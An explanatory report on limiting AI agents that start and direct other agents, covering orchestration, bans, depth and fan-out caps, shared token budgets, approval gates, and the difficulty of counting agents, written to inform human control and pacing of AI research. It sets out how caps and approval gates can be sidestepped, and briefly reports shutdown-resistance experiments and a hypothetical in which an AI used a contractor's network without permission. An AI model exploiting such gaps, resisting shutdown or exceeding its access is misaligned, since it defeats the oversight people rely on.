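# Restricting AI agents from creating and directing other AI agents

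## How one AI agent comes to direct others

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by taking actions, such as running a program or searching the web, and using each result to choose the next action. Several companies now offer agents that can start other agents, give them tasks and combine their results. Programmers use these groups of agents to write and test software, and AI companies use them to build AI. Limiting how far agents may direct other agents could conceivably slow AI research.

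The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, reported in its *Technical primer* in November 2026 that agents at AI companies write and run code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects, they also propose and test their own ideas. People still set the research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

### From a model to an agent

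The model inside an agent is usually a large language model, a program that receives text and continues it one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, using patterns it learned from very large amounts of data. Alone, it can only produce text, so it can't open a file or time a program. To let it act, developers wrap it in ordinary software, called a harness, and give it a list of tools. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format with the tool's name and inputs. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next.

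An agent is this exchange run in a loop. *Multi-agent*, a July 2026 guide from OpenAI, includes a sample program that works this way. The program sends the user's request and the list of tools to the model and collects the output. If the output contains tool calls, the program carries them out, appends the results to the history and sends the longer history back. This repeats, without anyone having to read the intermediate steps, until the model sends a reply with no tool calls, which is the answer.

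The customer's program and the company's model communicate through an API (application programming interface), a defined set of requests that one piece of software can send to another. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing the Agents API* advertised a working agent from a single API call that names the task, the model, the tools and the environment (the workspace where the agent's commands run). One line in the announcement's example switches on delegation to other agents.

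Agents are limited by the context window, the amount of text that a model can attend to at once. Everything in the loop goes into it, including the instructions, every file the agent opens and every error message. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* explains that this buildup slows the agent's responses and raises the cost (Claude Code is the company's programming agent). It can also make the work worse. OpenAI's *Subagents* uses the term "context pollution" for useful information getting buried under noisy output, and "context rot" for the decline in performance as a conversation fills with less relevant detail.

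Agents also use inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model. Every token an agent reads or writes requires some. More inference compute can improve an agent's results. AISI reported in mid-2026 that agents in its tests could solve harder tasks when it raised the cap on their compute.

### One request, six agents

The following case is invented, but it resembles a test that Anthropic runs on each model it releases. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account from June 2026 of how the company uses its Claude models to develop AI, describes the test. Claude gets some code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speedup. By April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was reaching about 52-fold, where a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours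 to reach 4-fold. (Anthropic warns that these multiples depend on how much slack the starting code has, and that nobody should read them as speedups of real training.)

Suppose a researcher has a program that trains a small model in 60 minutes. She sends an agent one request, to make the program faster without lowering the trained model's test score. The agent reads the code, runs it once to see where the time goes, and finds five changes worth trying. It becomes an orchestrator instead of trying them one after another. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a goal into tasks, assigns them to other agents and combines what they return.

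The orchestrator makes five tool calls, each of which starts a subagent (an agent that another agent starts and gives a task). Each call includes written instructions. One subagent is told something like: "The program spends a third of its time waiting for data. Work only on the loading code, in your own copy. Don't touch the model or the test. Report the new running time, the test score and your exact changes." A second subagent tries storing numbers with fewer digits, and a third tries fusing many small calculations into fewer large ones. The fourth tries larger batches (more examples processed at once), and the fifth tries a different rule for updating the model after each batch.

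Those instructions matter because a subagent may have little other information about the job. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent in Claude Code normally starts with a fresh context window. It gets standing material such as the project's general instructions, but not the conversation so far or the files that the main agent has already read. Claude writes the subagent a message that summarizes the task.

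The five agents now work in parallel, each on its own copy of the code. Each agent edits the code, runs it, reads and fixes any errors, times the result and tries again. The orchestrator eventually receives five reports.

| What the subagent tried | Running time | Test score | What the orchestrator does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster data loading | 45 min | Unchanged | Merges it |
| Numbers with fewer digits | 46 min | Unchanged | Merges it |
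| Fused calculations | 51 min | Unchanged | Merges it |
| Larger batches | 38 min | Lower | Discards it |
| Different update rule | 61 min | Unchanged | Discards it |

The larger batches gave the fastest program of the five, but they lowered the score, so the orchestrator drops them. It combines the three useful changes in one program and runs it. The combined program takes 24 minutes, which is 2.5 times as fast as the original. It would have taken 22 minutes if the savings didn't overlap a little. The orchestrator then writes to the researcher with the new running time and a list of the three changes. She has written one message and read one, and unless she looks further, she won't learn that a subagent tried larger batches or why the orchestrator rejected them.

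### The four acts that a limit might target

A rule could single out four things the orchestrator did in this example: it created agents, assigned them work, pooled their results, and did all of this without human review.

An orchestrator often creates a subagent and assigns it work in a single step. In the July version of OpenAI's system, the `spawn_agent` action starts a subagent and gives it its first task. A separate action, `followup_task`, gives more work to an existing subagent, so an orchestrator with five subagents can give all five new tasks without creating a sixth.

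Pooling means combining the outputs of several agents into one result or decision. It covers merging the three changes as well as deciding to discard two of them. OpenAI lists six actions its models can use to manage subagents: creating one, messaging it, giving it further work, waiting for it, interrupting it, and listing the agents and their status. None of these is for pooling. The orchestrator pools outputs by reading the reports and writing an answer, much as it would with any other text.

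A person may review delegation at several points, or at none. One such point is the decision to delegate. In May 2026 OpenAI told users that Codex, its programming agent, should start subagents only when a user explicitly asked for them. By September OpenAI offered a setting named Ultra, for eligible accounts and supported models, that lets ChatGPT delegate suitable work on its own initiative. At the other settings, the user or the project's instructions must still call for delegation. Claude Code has no such general rule. Claude compares the task with a written description of each available subagent and delegates when they match.

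People can also become involved later. When a subagent in Claude Code reaches an action that needs permission, a prompt naming the subagent appears in the user's session, and Anthropic specifies that no message from another agent counts as the user's approval. Users can switch most of these prompts off. Even with the prompts on, each approval covers a single action, such as a command that changes a file. In the example, the researcher could approve every command and still have no say in how the orchestrator divided the work or which results it kept.

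### Why developers build systems this way

The obvious reason to use subagents is speed. If five independent tasks take an hour each, five subagents can finish them all in about an hour. OpenAI's later *Multi-agent* guide, for the Agents API, recommends subagents for independent tasks such as reviewing separate documents or investigating different possible causes of a failure. It advises developers to keep short tasks and interdependent steps with the main agent. Agents that edit the same files have to coordinate their changes, which reduces the time saved.

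Delegating also saves space in the orchestrator's context window. A subagent can read thousands of lines of test output in its own window and send back a paragraph, leaving the orchestrator's window clear for the goal and the decisions. Anthropic recommends a subagent whenever a side task would flood the main conversation with material that nobody will need again. Subagents also make it possible to do some jobs that are too large for a single window. OpenAI gives the example of a document several million tokens long, which Codex can divide among subagents that each return the main points of their part.

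Separate agents can also specialize. Developers can give each one its own instructions, tools and model. Explore, one of Claude Code's built-in subagents, searches through code and has no tools for editing files. A developer who wants a cheap reviewer can write a short file that describes one and assigns it a smaller model. In March 2026, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a typical request from OpenAI's documentation, about a settings window that fails to save. One agent reproduces the fault in a browser, another traces the code responsible, and a third makes the smallest repair that works. Willison (2026) wrote that the pattern was by then "widely supported in coding agents". Nine months earlier, he had written that he used to be "pretty skeptical" of such systems, and that Anthropic's description of its own multi-agent research tool had changed his mind.

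A subagent can also start subagents. In Anthropic's example, a code reviewer starts a separate agent to verify each fault it finds, and only the reviewer's summary goes back to the main conversation. Using subagents takes more inference compute than a single agent would use on a comparable job, because each subagent runs the model and tools itself. Anthropic counts a subagent's requests toward the same usage limits as the user's main conversation. Developers can set other limits, such as how many subagents run at once (six by default in OpenAI's Agents API).

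Inside AI companies, agents now take on long tasks. Anthropic's June 2026 account divides the company's history into stages, from people writing code on laptops, through chatbots that supplied short snippets, to the present, in which agents "delegate hours of work to other agents". The growth in what one agent can do alone helps to explain this, because delegating hours of work is only useful if the agent receiving it can stay on task that long. Anthropic cites estimates by METR, a group that measures the length of tasks a model can complete about half the time, based on how long they take a person. The estimate was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later.

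Anthropic also describes a research project in which agents worked in parallel on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings. The score measured how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, for about $18,000 in compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells.

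A limit on delegation between AI agents would be an attempt to pace AI, meaning to slow its progress without stopping it so that safety work and institutions can keep up, by keeping the amount of AI work tied to the number of people who can direct it. AISI describes a potential feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and that research produces more capable AI. As long as a person has to set each agent's task and read its results, the amount of AI work in that loop depends partly on how many people are available to do this. Anthropic reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at the company, and that each engineer or researcher now steers far more work than before. It expects each employee of a future company to sit on top of a "pyramid of agents". In such a pyramid, agents near the top set tasks and read results for the agents below them, so a company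 with enough inference compute could add more agents without adding people. Anthropic does not propose a limit on delegation in that account, although it does want the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI development.

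## The rules that could be written: bans, caps and approval gates

A rule on delegation could forbid agents from starting other agents, cap how many they start, or require a person's approval first. Most of these rules already exist as settings in agent software, which companies use to control costs and stop runaway jobs. Although their stated purposes don't include slowing AI research, the settings are precise enough to show what each rule would prevent and what it would still allow.

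### Bans

The simplest rule bans agents from spawning, or starting, new agents. Current products make such a ban easy to switch on. OpenAI's Codex has a setting that disables all of its multi-agent tools. In Claude Code, a user can leave the tool that starts subagents off an agent's list of tools, and Anthropic confirms that the agent then can't use it to spawn subagents.

Under a ban, the agent in the earlier example would have to try its five changes to the training program one at a time. One timed run of each change takes 241 minutes in total, while five subagents working in parallel would need 61 minutes, the length of the slowest run. The ban would delay the researcher by about three hours. She could get most of that time back by opening five sessions herself, writing five sets of instructions and reading five reports. If the ban is meant for pacing, this is roughly the intended effect.

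She could also write a script that opens the sessions, or have an agent write it. Claude Code already has a feature of this kind, called dynamic workflows. Claude writes a short program that starts the subagents, stores their intermediate results and determines what runs next. Anthropic distinguishes this from ordinary delegation, in which Claude decides turn by turn what to spawn. A third-party guide, Agentic AI's *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, gives the limits as 16 agents at once and 1,000 in total per run. Read literally, a ban on agents starting agents wouldn't cover these subagents, because a script starts them.

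A ban on spawning also leaves agents free to direct agents that already exist. A person could start a hundred agents and tell one of them to assign work to the other 99. To prevent this, the ban would have to cover assigning work as well as creating agents.

A narrower ban could apply only to AI research, leaving law firms and online shops free to use as many subagents as they like. It would cost the rest of the economy much less, but AI research is hard to distinguish from ordinary programming. Making a program load data faster is AI research if the program trains a model and ordinary programming if it runs a payroll, and one improvement to a shared software library can serve both. The rule could instead cover everything that agents do inside the companies that train the largest models. That would be easier to apply, but it would also restrict agents in those companies' accounting departments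 and miss AI research done elsewhere.

### How fast a tree of agents grows

Caps allow some spawning. The two most common ones limit the shape of the tree. Depth is the number of levels of delegation below the first agent, and fan-out is the number of subagents that one agent has running at once. Suppose every agent above the bottom level has *b* subagents, and the tree is *d* levels deep. The first level then has *b* agents, the second has *b*², and the number of agents below the first one is

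*b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d*

The table gives this total for several values.

| Depth | Fan-out 1 | Fan-out 3 | Fan-out 5 | Fan-out 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 30 | 420 |
| 3 | 3 | 39 | 155 | 8,420 |
| 4 | 4 | 120 | 780 | 168,420 |
| 5 | 5 | 363 | 3,905 | 3,368,420 |

OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, caps both the depth of nesting and the number of active subagents per agent. According to OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, both caps default to 5, and the defaults were still the same in late October 2026. They allow 3,905 descendants at once. Lowering the depth to 2 reduces that to 30. Keeping the depth at 5 and allowing 20 subagents per agent, the highest value the program accepts, raises it to more than three million. No ordinary computer could run that many, since the agents all share the resources of one coordinating process. The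 hardware or the bill would probably stop most users well before even 3,905.

Neither cap alone limits the total number of agents. If depth is capped at 1 but fan-out is unlimited, a single orchestrator could start a thousand subagents directly. A fan-out cap of five without a depth cap would still allow each level of the tree to have five times as many agents as the level above it.

A fan-out of one is the exception, because growth is then linear. GitHub's Agentic Workflows run agents in response to events in a code repository, such as a new bug report, and by default each workflow may assign work to only one agent. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* gives the purpose of this limit as "Prevent agent cascades", with the example of a workflow that spawns three agents, each of which spawns three more.

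Linear growth can still go on for a long time. If each agent in a chain starts one successor and then finishes, more than one rarely runs at a time, but the chain continues until something else ends it. GitHub stops an agent's run after 20 minutes by default, so a chain whose agents each used the full time would run 72 agents a day. Users can raise the limit of one successor per agent, but they can't turn off the 10-second delay that GitHub inserts between assignments. The delay spreads out bursts but barely affects agents that run for minutes.

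### Why local caps do not bound the total

OpenClaw's cap of five applies to each agent separately, as does a second cap, eight by default, on how many subagents may execute at the same time. OpenClaw's *Sub-agent concurrency, recovery, and stopping* specifies that a nested orchestrator's subagents count against that orchestrator's budget, not its parent's. When the main agent starts an orchestrator, it fills one of its own five places and creates five new ones a level down. In a full tree, the main agent and the first four levels of subagents total 781 agents. Each can have five subagents, so the tree can hold 3,905 subagents without any agent exceeding its limit.

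According to OpenClaw's documentation, its caps don't limit the total number of agents running at once. Another copy of the documentation lists "Global concurrency" among the limits, so the program may once have had a cap on the whole tree of agents, or the two copies may use different words for the same thing.

A tree-wide cap counts every descendant toward a single limit. OpenAI's Responses API allows three active subagents by default, whether they run side by side or form a chain of children and grandchildren. The API has no fixed limit on depth, and customers can set the cap as high as they like.

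Claude Code lets subagents nest three layers deep and caps the number running at once across a session at 20. Once the cap is reached, an attempt to spawn another fails with an error message that includes an instruction not to retry. If each agent had five subagents, three layers would hold 155, so the cap of 20 is the main constraint. However, resumed subagents count toward the cap without being checked against it, so they can push the number running past 20. The cap also doesn't apply in sessions that use ultracode, a setting under which Claude plans a workflow for every substantial task.

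Codex has moved from a depth limit to a session-wide cap. In June 2026, its defaults were six open agent threads and a depth of 1. At that depth, the main agent could start subagents, but they couldn't start more. OpenAI advised users to keep that setting unless they specifically needed more depth, because a higher value could turn broad instructions into "repeated fan-out". By September, the documented options no longer included a depth setting but still had a cap on open threads per session, with a default used if the user doesn't set one. OpenAI's *示例配置* (a sample configuration, in Chinese) sets the cap at six.

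| Software, with date of documentation | Depth | Agents at once | Total over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, October 2026 | 5 | 5 per agent | No general limit listed |
| Claude Code, November 2026 | 3 | 20 per session | No limit |
| Codex, September 2026 | No setting listed | One cap per session | No setting listed |
| OpenAI's Responses API, November 2026 | No fixed limit | 3 per tree | No fixed limit |

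Even a cap on a whole tree of agents covers only the agents that the software counts as part of it. OpenClaw has a separate mode called Swarm, which limits a whole group to 32 agents running at once and 200 in total. But if an agent in the group starts an ordinary subagent, that subagent counts against the agent's own allowance instead of the group's limits. OpenClaw can also run Codex, and any subagents that Codex starts follow Codex's limits, independently of OpenClaw's queues. To set one limit for all these agents, a developer would have to add a shared count that both programs update.

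### Totals over time and shared budgets

A cap on the number of agents running at once doesn't limit the total number created. If a session keeps 20 subagents running around the clock and each finishes in ten minutes, it uses 2,880 a day. Anthropic states that there is no limit on the total over a session.

A lifetime cap, such as the limit of 1,000 agents per workflow run, closes that gap. But an orchestrator near the limit can keep its subagents longer and give them follow-up tasks, which don't add to the count. The cap therefore doesn't directly limit how much work the agents do, which is what matters for research.

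A shared budget comes closer to measuring how much work the agents do. All the agents in a tree draw on one fixed allowance of tokens, so an orchestrator could divide a task among two subagents or two hundred without getting any extra computing power. OpenAI's sample configuration for Codex includes such a budget, which is still under development and off by default.

*Rollout Token Budgets and Multi-Agent Delegation* (Vaughan, 2026) gives an example with a budget of one million tokens. Tokens the model writes count in full, and tokens it reads count for a tenth. Reminders go out as the budget runs down, first when 500,000 tokens remain and last when 10,000 remain. Agents partway through a response can overshoot the budget, so Vaughan's formula for setting a safe limit adds one maximum-length response for each agent that may be running. With six agents and responses of up to 10,000 tokens,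 that comes to 60,000 tokens, or 6% of the million.

A shared budget seems the best cap for pacing research, since it is the hardest to get around by rearranging the tree of agents. It still wouldn't limit the amount of research to a set level, because a better model gets more done with the same number of tokens. A user who used up the budget could also start a second tree with a new one, unless the rule covered that too.

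### Approval gates and inherited permissions

An approval gate is a point where work stops until a person reviews it and allows it to continue. Claude Code has one for workflows. According to Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code*, the program shows the user what is about to run and asks for confirmation the first time a workflow triggers. The user can read the script before deciding, and a single approval can cover as many as 1,000 agents.

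The gate is also easy to remove. Someone who runs a saved workflow by name can choose to skip the prompt for that workflow in future. Developers who run Claude Code from their own programs never see the prompt, and can let workflows start under a standing permission rule or leave the decision to an automatic classifier. GitHub users can set up a stricter gate, which makes a workflow that tries to start another one wait until a designated reviewer approves.

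How much an approval gate slows things down depends mostly on what each approval covers. If a person had to approve every agent in OpenClaw's full tree and spent one minute on each, approving them all would take 65 hours. A single approval for the whole tree would take one minute. Neither figure includes the time a reviewer would need to understand the request.

Another rule could bar a subagent from holding more permissions than its parent. This wouldn't limit the number of agents, but it would help enforce the other rules by stopping an agent from handing a forbidden step to a subagent without the same restriction. For example, an agent that may not spawn others shouldn't be able to ask a less restricted agent to do it.

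Current software partly follows this rule. An OpenClaw subagent starts with the requester's tool policy, and at the maximum depth it loses the tools for spawning. Codex subagents inherit the user's sandbox policy, which restricts the files and network connections that an agent can reach. In Claude Code, a subagent normally gets the main conversation's permissions, but its definition can connect it to outside services that the main conversation can't use. If the main conversation is in the default mode, where Claude asks before acting, the definition can also put the subagent in a more permissive mode, though not the one that bypasses permission checks.

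### From cost control to pacing

Companies set these limits for practical reasons. OpenAI warned that deeper delegation brings higher token use, slower responses and more load on the user's own computer, and said that a cap on threads doesn't remove its "cost and predictability risks". GitHub wants to keep runaway workflows from exhausting its AI resources. The cap of 1,000 agents in a Claude Code workflow guards against endless loops.

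Limits also help operators recover when something goes wrong. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, examines failures that include agent populations replicating and capturing shared infrastructure. An operator facing such a population would want a cap on its size and the resources it can use, a limited lifespan for each agent, and a shutdown that passes from each agent to the agents it created.

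OpenClaw shows how time limits can conflict with rules that stop an agent's descendants along with it. Users can set a time limit for subagents, and the example in the documentation uses 15 minutes. They can also stop an orchestrator by command, which cancels its descendants as well. But when a parent runs out of time, its subagents keep running. Some commands that agents deliberately started in the background keep running even after an explicit stop. An operator who relied on time limits alone could therefore end up with working agents and no orchestrator above them.

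Reid and colleagues sort deployments by who governs the agents. An organisation that governs all of the agents can apply controls to the whole system, but once agents from several organisations interact, each organisation has less and less control. An AI company's internal research is mostly of the first type, so the company could probably enforce a tree-wide cap on it. Reid and colleagues make no policy recommendations, and their practical advice is for organisations that want their agents to work safely. But under a pacing limit, a company would have to accept less output even from agents that are working well.

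That changes who has to control the setting. Users or administrators can raise or switch off nearly every limit described here, which makes sense when they pay the bill. Heavy users also get exemptions. Ultracode sessions are exempt from Claude Code's cap of 20, and GitHub's optional limit on how often each person can trigger a workflow exempts, by default, anyone with permission to change the repository. A pacing limit would most need to cover these users. It would also need a number that the company couldn't change alone and that a software update couldn't quietly drop, as happened to the depth setting in Codex.

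A pacing limit would also have to count across sessions. The number of subagents running at a company is at most the number of people, times the sessions each person has open, times the subagents allowed per session. Software defaults mostly cap subagents per session. At a company where 1,000 researchers each keep ten Claude Code sessions open, a cap of 20 per session permits 200,000 subagents. Cutting the cap to ten would halve that, but each researcher could undo the cut by opening ten more sessions. To tie the amount of AI work to the number of people, the rule would need a cap or budget for each person that covers every session they start and every session that agents or scripts start on their behalf.

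## Telling a subagent from a tool call

A cap on subagents works only if a person or program can tell when an agent has started one. One objection is that this is impossible, because an agent starts a subagent with a tool call, just as it runs a search or adds up numbers. If these calls can't be told apart, a limit on subagents has to cover every tool or none.

### What the objection gets right

The objection is right about how the software works. As *Bounded Agents* (2026), a paper on the security of delegation, explains, the same kind of tool call can go to a local function or to a cloud service. *Subagents vs Agent Skills* (2026) defines a subagent as one more tool. In slightly simplified notation, the definition is

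*E*(*k*, *x*) = *r*_T

Here *E* is the software that runs tools, *k* is the subagent, *x* is the task it receives, and *r*_T is its response on its last turn, *T*. Between receiving *x* and returning *r*_T, the subagent works in its own context and can make many tool calls. The caller sends an input and sees only the result, as it would with a calculator.

In an example from OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a developer defines an agent called Summarizer and then, with a few more lines of code, gives it to a main agent as a tool named `summarize_text`. The tool's description mentions summaries but not agents. A limit on subagents that exempted tool calls would therefore exempt most delegation. In *SearchSwarm* (2026), a web research system, subagent calls made up over 70% of the main agent's tool calls on two benchmarks and 43–51% on two others.

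Tool names don't help much either, and a law that listed them could be out of date by the next release. A Claude Code user can block delegation by denying the `Agent` tool, but Anthropic called the same tool `Task` until version 2.1.63. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, found five that could start subagents, through quite different mechanisms. Codex has a set of tools including `spawn_agent` and `close_agent`, OpenCode has one called `task`, and Cline has `new_task` and `use_subagents`.

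A request to a subagent can look the same as a request to any other tool, but developers already distinguish the two by what happens after the call. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) recommends a script for a predictable action on a file and a subagent for independent judgment. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for delegation, includes instructions to delegate a subtask only if its result can be verified independently and it needs more than one reasoning step or more than one tool call in series. *SemaClaw* (2026) distinguishes a subagent by its separate context window.

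### Five tests

These ideas suggest five tests. Under each one, a call counts as delegation to a subagent if the statement is true.

1. Instance: the call starts a new loop in which a model chooses actions and sees the results, with a context window separate from the caller's.
2. Model: a model does at least part of the work between the request and the reply.
3. Discretion: the recipient gets a goal and chooses how to reach it, instead of following a fixed procedure.
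4. Permissions or memory: the recipient can reach files, services or stored information that the caller can't, or it keeps a memory of its own after the call ends.
5. Compute: the call leads to more than a set amount of inference compute. The threshold here is an invented one of 100,000 tokens read or written, adding together all the model calls that one request or script sets off.

Scoring the tests requires deciding which cases should count. Since the purpose is pacing, a case should count if an AI agent, rather than a person, puts more AI labor to work, unless that labor is only a small step the agent could just as easily have done itself. Some of the judgments below are debatable.

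### Eight hard cases

A calculator contains no model and has no discretion, so every test correctly leaves it out.

Suppose an agent sends a 5,000-token web page to a model and gets back a 300-token summary. This shouldn't count as using a subagent, but it does under the model test. The other tests exclude it because the model makes one pass over one page and has little to decide except the wording.

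A search service with a model inside is similar. Say the model rewrites the query and ranks 20 results, always in that order, using about 20,000 tokens. The model test wrongly counts this. So does the permissions test, because the service can search an index that the caller can't reach directly. (A service that sent out its own agents for half an hour should count, but the caller might not be able to tell, which is a general problem with services run by other companies.)

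In the fourth case, an agent writes a short script that sends each log from 10,000 training runs to a model and asks whether the run failed and why. At 1,000 tokens per log, the job takes 10 million tokens. A person who spent three minutes on each log would need 500 hours. This should count because an agent started a large amount of AI labor. But no single call starts a loop, gives the model any real discretion or comes with its own permissions, so it fails three of the five tests.

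*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a general-purpose system that stores a long prompt as a variable in a programming environment. A model then writes code that calls a model on pieces of the prompt. The code can make these calls in a loop, so the number of calls can grow with the length of the prompt or even with the square of that length. From the outside, the system takes in text and returns text, as an ordinary model does.

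A script can also start full agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives an example in which one subagent lists the files in a folder and the script starts another subagent for each file. All of these would count as subagents under the instance test.

In the fifth case, a program sends a model the same hard question 100 times, scores the answers and keeps the best. The developer set this up, and no agent assigned any work, so it shouldn't count as delegation. But the model chooses its own approach on each attempt, and 100 attempts at 3,000 tokens each use 300,000 tokens, so the case counts as delegation under the discretion and compute tests. It also counts under the model test. There is more reason to cover this case under a limit on pooling, because the program reduces 100 outputs to one.

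When one agent plays five roles in turn (planner, programmer, tester and so on), it makes no call to another agent, and no test counts the roles as subagents. But if the harness hides the earlier text each time the role changes and passes on only the result, the five roles are in effect five subagents that run one at a time. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a setup like this in two equivalent ways, either as a model that hands a subproblem to a child instance or as a single model that keeps a stack of separate texts and sees only the top one.

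A copy that an agent makes of itself should clearly count as a subagent. Claude Code calls such a copy a fork, and it starts with the whole conversation so far. The permissions test misses a fork because it has the same instructions, tools and model as the original. The compute test catches it if the conversation is long, say 150,000 tokens, but could miss a copy made early on. Anthropic lets a fork start other kinds of subagents, but not another fork.

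In the last case, a person writes a program that starts 20 agents every night, each with its own login and instructions that the person wrote. No agent started them, so a ban on agents starting agents shouldn't apply, but they count as subagents under all five tests.

The table gives the results, with errors in bold. A bold "Yes" is a false positive and a bold "No" is a false negative.

| Case | Should count? | Instance | Model | Discretion | Permissions or memory | Compute |
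|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| One call to summarize a page | No | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |
| Search service with a model inside | No | No | **Yes** | No | **Yes** | No |
| Agent's script that calls a model 10,000 times | Yes | **No** | Yes | **No** | **No** | Yes |
| 100 sampled answers, best one kept | No | No | **Yes** | **Yes** | No | **Yes** |
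| One agent in five roles | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Agent that copies itself | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| Person's program that starts agents on a schedule | No | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **Yes** |
| False positives | | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| False negatives | | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The instance and compute tests make the fewest errors, two each, but that ranking depends on the judgments in the second column. If the 100 sampled answers should count, the compute test makes one error and the instance test makes three.

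None of these tests works for the scheduled program, because they all depend on what receives the call rather than who decided to make it. A ban on agents starting agents therefore needs the added condition that an agent or an agent's script made the call. Software can partly track who made a call. In one mode, Claude Code uses a classifier to approve or block actions. When a workflow script gives a subagent instructions, Claude Code labels them as text the script computed, so that the classifier won't treat them as the user's request.

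But if an agent drafts the nightly program and an engineer approves it after a quick look, it's hard to say whether a person or an agent started the 20 agents. The program also matters for pacing, whoever wrote it, because it starts 7,300 agents a year. A ban on agents starting agents shouldn't cover it, but a cap on how many agents each person can run should.

### How many agents are there?

A cap on the number of agents also requires a way to count them. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical user in 2030 who lets Claude speed up a home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, which bring in models from other companies and an outside network-mapping service. Three months later, the FBI arrives because one of these AIs used a defense contractor's network without permission. The 18 Claudes could be counted as one agent, since they started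 as identical copies, or as 18, since each has its own task and memory.

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of AI identity. Thin identity connects each action by an AI to a responsible person, much as banks have to know who is behind a transaction. Thick identity, which is harder to establish, means sorting AIs into lasting agents with coherent goals, so that the law can penalize an agent itself, for instance by taking its assets. They argue that the law will need both, because even careful owners can't foresee or monitor everything their agents do.

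A story about identical twins, Anna and Betty, illustrates thick identity. Whenever either twin does something wrong, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, blaming Anna doesn't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if both twins are happy as long as either gets what she wants, punishing one leaves the other free to carry on for both, so the law has to treat them as a single agent. By this standard, whether two running copies of Claude are one agent or two depends on how their goals are related.

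It is hard to tell whether copies of a model have the same goals, because nobody can read goals from a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), and copies that behave alike may be pursuing different things. Copies can share only their weights, or also their instructions or an entire conversation. An agent can also change gradually, through new weights and instructions, until nothing of the original is left.

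Arbel and colleagues cite one experiment by Palisade Research, which tests whether models resist being shut down. Palisade told some models that the computer hosted "the only copy of you", and resistance increased among models that already showed it. To Arbel and colleagues, this suggests that some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak because Palisade also told the models, in the same message, that they would never run again.

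One model might even contain several agents. The LessWrong essay *different senses in which two ais can be the same* considers a model that is trained one way to write code and another way to critique it. The essay suggests that if the model can tell which task it's doing, it may be useful to think of it as two agents. The agent with five roles could then be more than one agent, even though only one loop is running.

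For pacing, a cap should count running loops rather than distinct goals. Eighteen copies with the same goal can still do 18 agents' worth of work at once. If copies with the same goal counted as one agent, a company could run a thousand of them under a cap of one, and it would prefer them to share a goal anyway. Software can count loops without any information about goals.

Thin identity is more useful for pacing, since a cap on each person's agents only works if every running agent can be traced to someone. Tracing gets harder when an orchestrator delegates to agents from other companies. Srinivasan (2026) argues that the liability rules now being developed for AI agents assume a single agent, an assumption that already fails for this kind of delegation.

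Arbel and colleagues propose solving both identity problems with the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a legal entity that people own and AIs run. Each of its official actions would carry a digital certificate. Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to develop through competition. The AIs running an A-corp would want to share its money and compute only with AIs that have the same goals, and A-corps whose AIs chose badly would eventually run out of both.

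That prediction is speculative, but the ownership records could help enforce a cap. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), owners would have to identify themselves when they formed an A-corp and publicly record any change in ownership. The A-corp wouldn't itself limit delegation, since the proposal is meant to let "arbitrary collections of AI entities" act autonomously.

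### Limits on autonomous operation

Another approach is to limit how much a system does on its own, regardless of how many agents are involved. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes this to protect against human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Each action available to an agent, such as searching the web, should be harmless by itself under normal conditions, but a sequence of thousands of them might cause harm. Agents would therefore have to stop after a set number of actions and consult a person.

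The limit would rise with experience. In the simplest version, agents may take *T* actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk. For several agents working together, the limit applies to a graph of all their actions and the links between them. A graph of *N* actions is acceptable once graphs of *N* − 1 actions have a good enough record.

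This approach makes it less important to tell a subagent from a tool. Suppose that, in the earlier example of the slow training program, the orchestrator takes 20 actions and each of the five subagents takes 40, for a total of 220. Under a limit of 100, the system would have to stop twice to consult the researcher, just as it would if a single agent took all 220 actions.

The required evidence is a weak point because testing could cover only a negligible share of the possible action sequences. With only ten possible actions at each step, there are 10^100 sequences of 100 actions. Regulators would have to assume that the untested sequences resemble the tested ones.

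Another weakness is that developers could choose what counts as one action. Osogami would have developers submit a list of permitted actions, a limit on consecutive actions, an explanation of how they count actions, and evidence of safety. They could count only actions with outside effects, such as API calls, and leave out internal reasoning. By that count, the script that reads 10,000 logs takes at least 10,000 actions. But a developer could define "run a script" as a single action, and the whole job would count as one.

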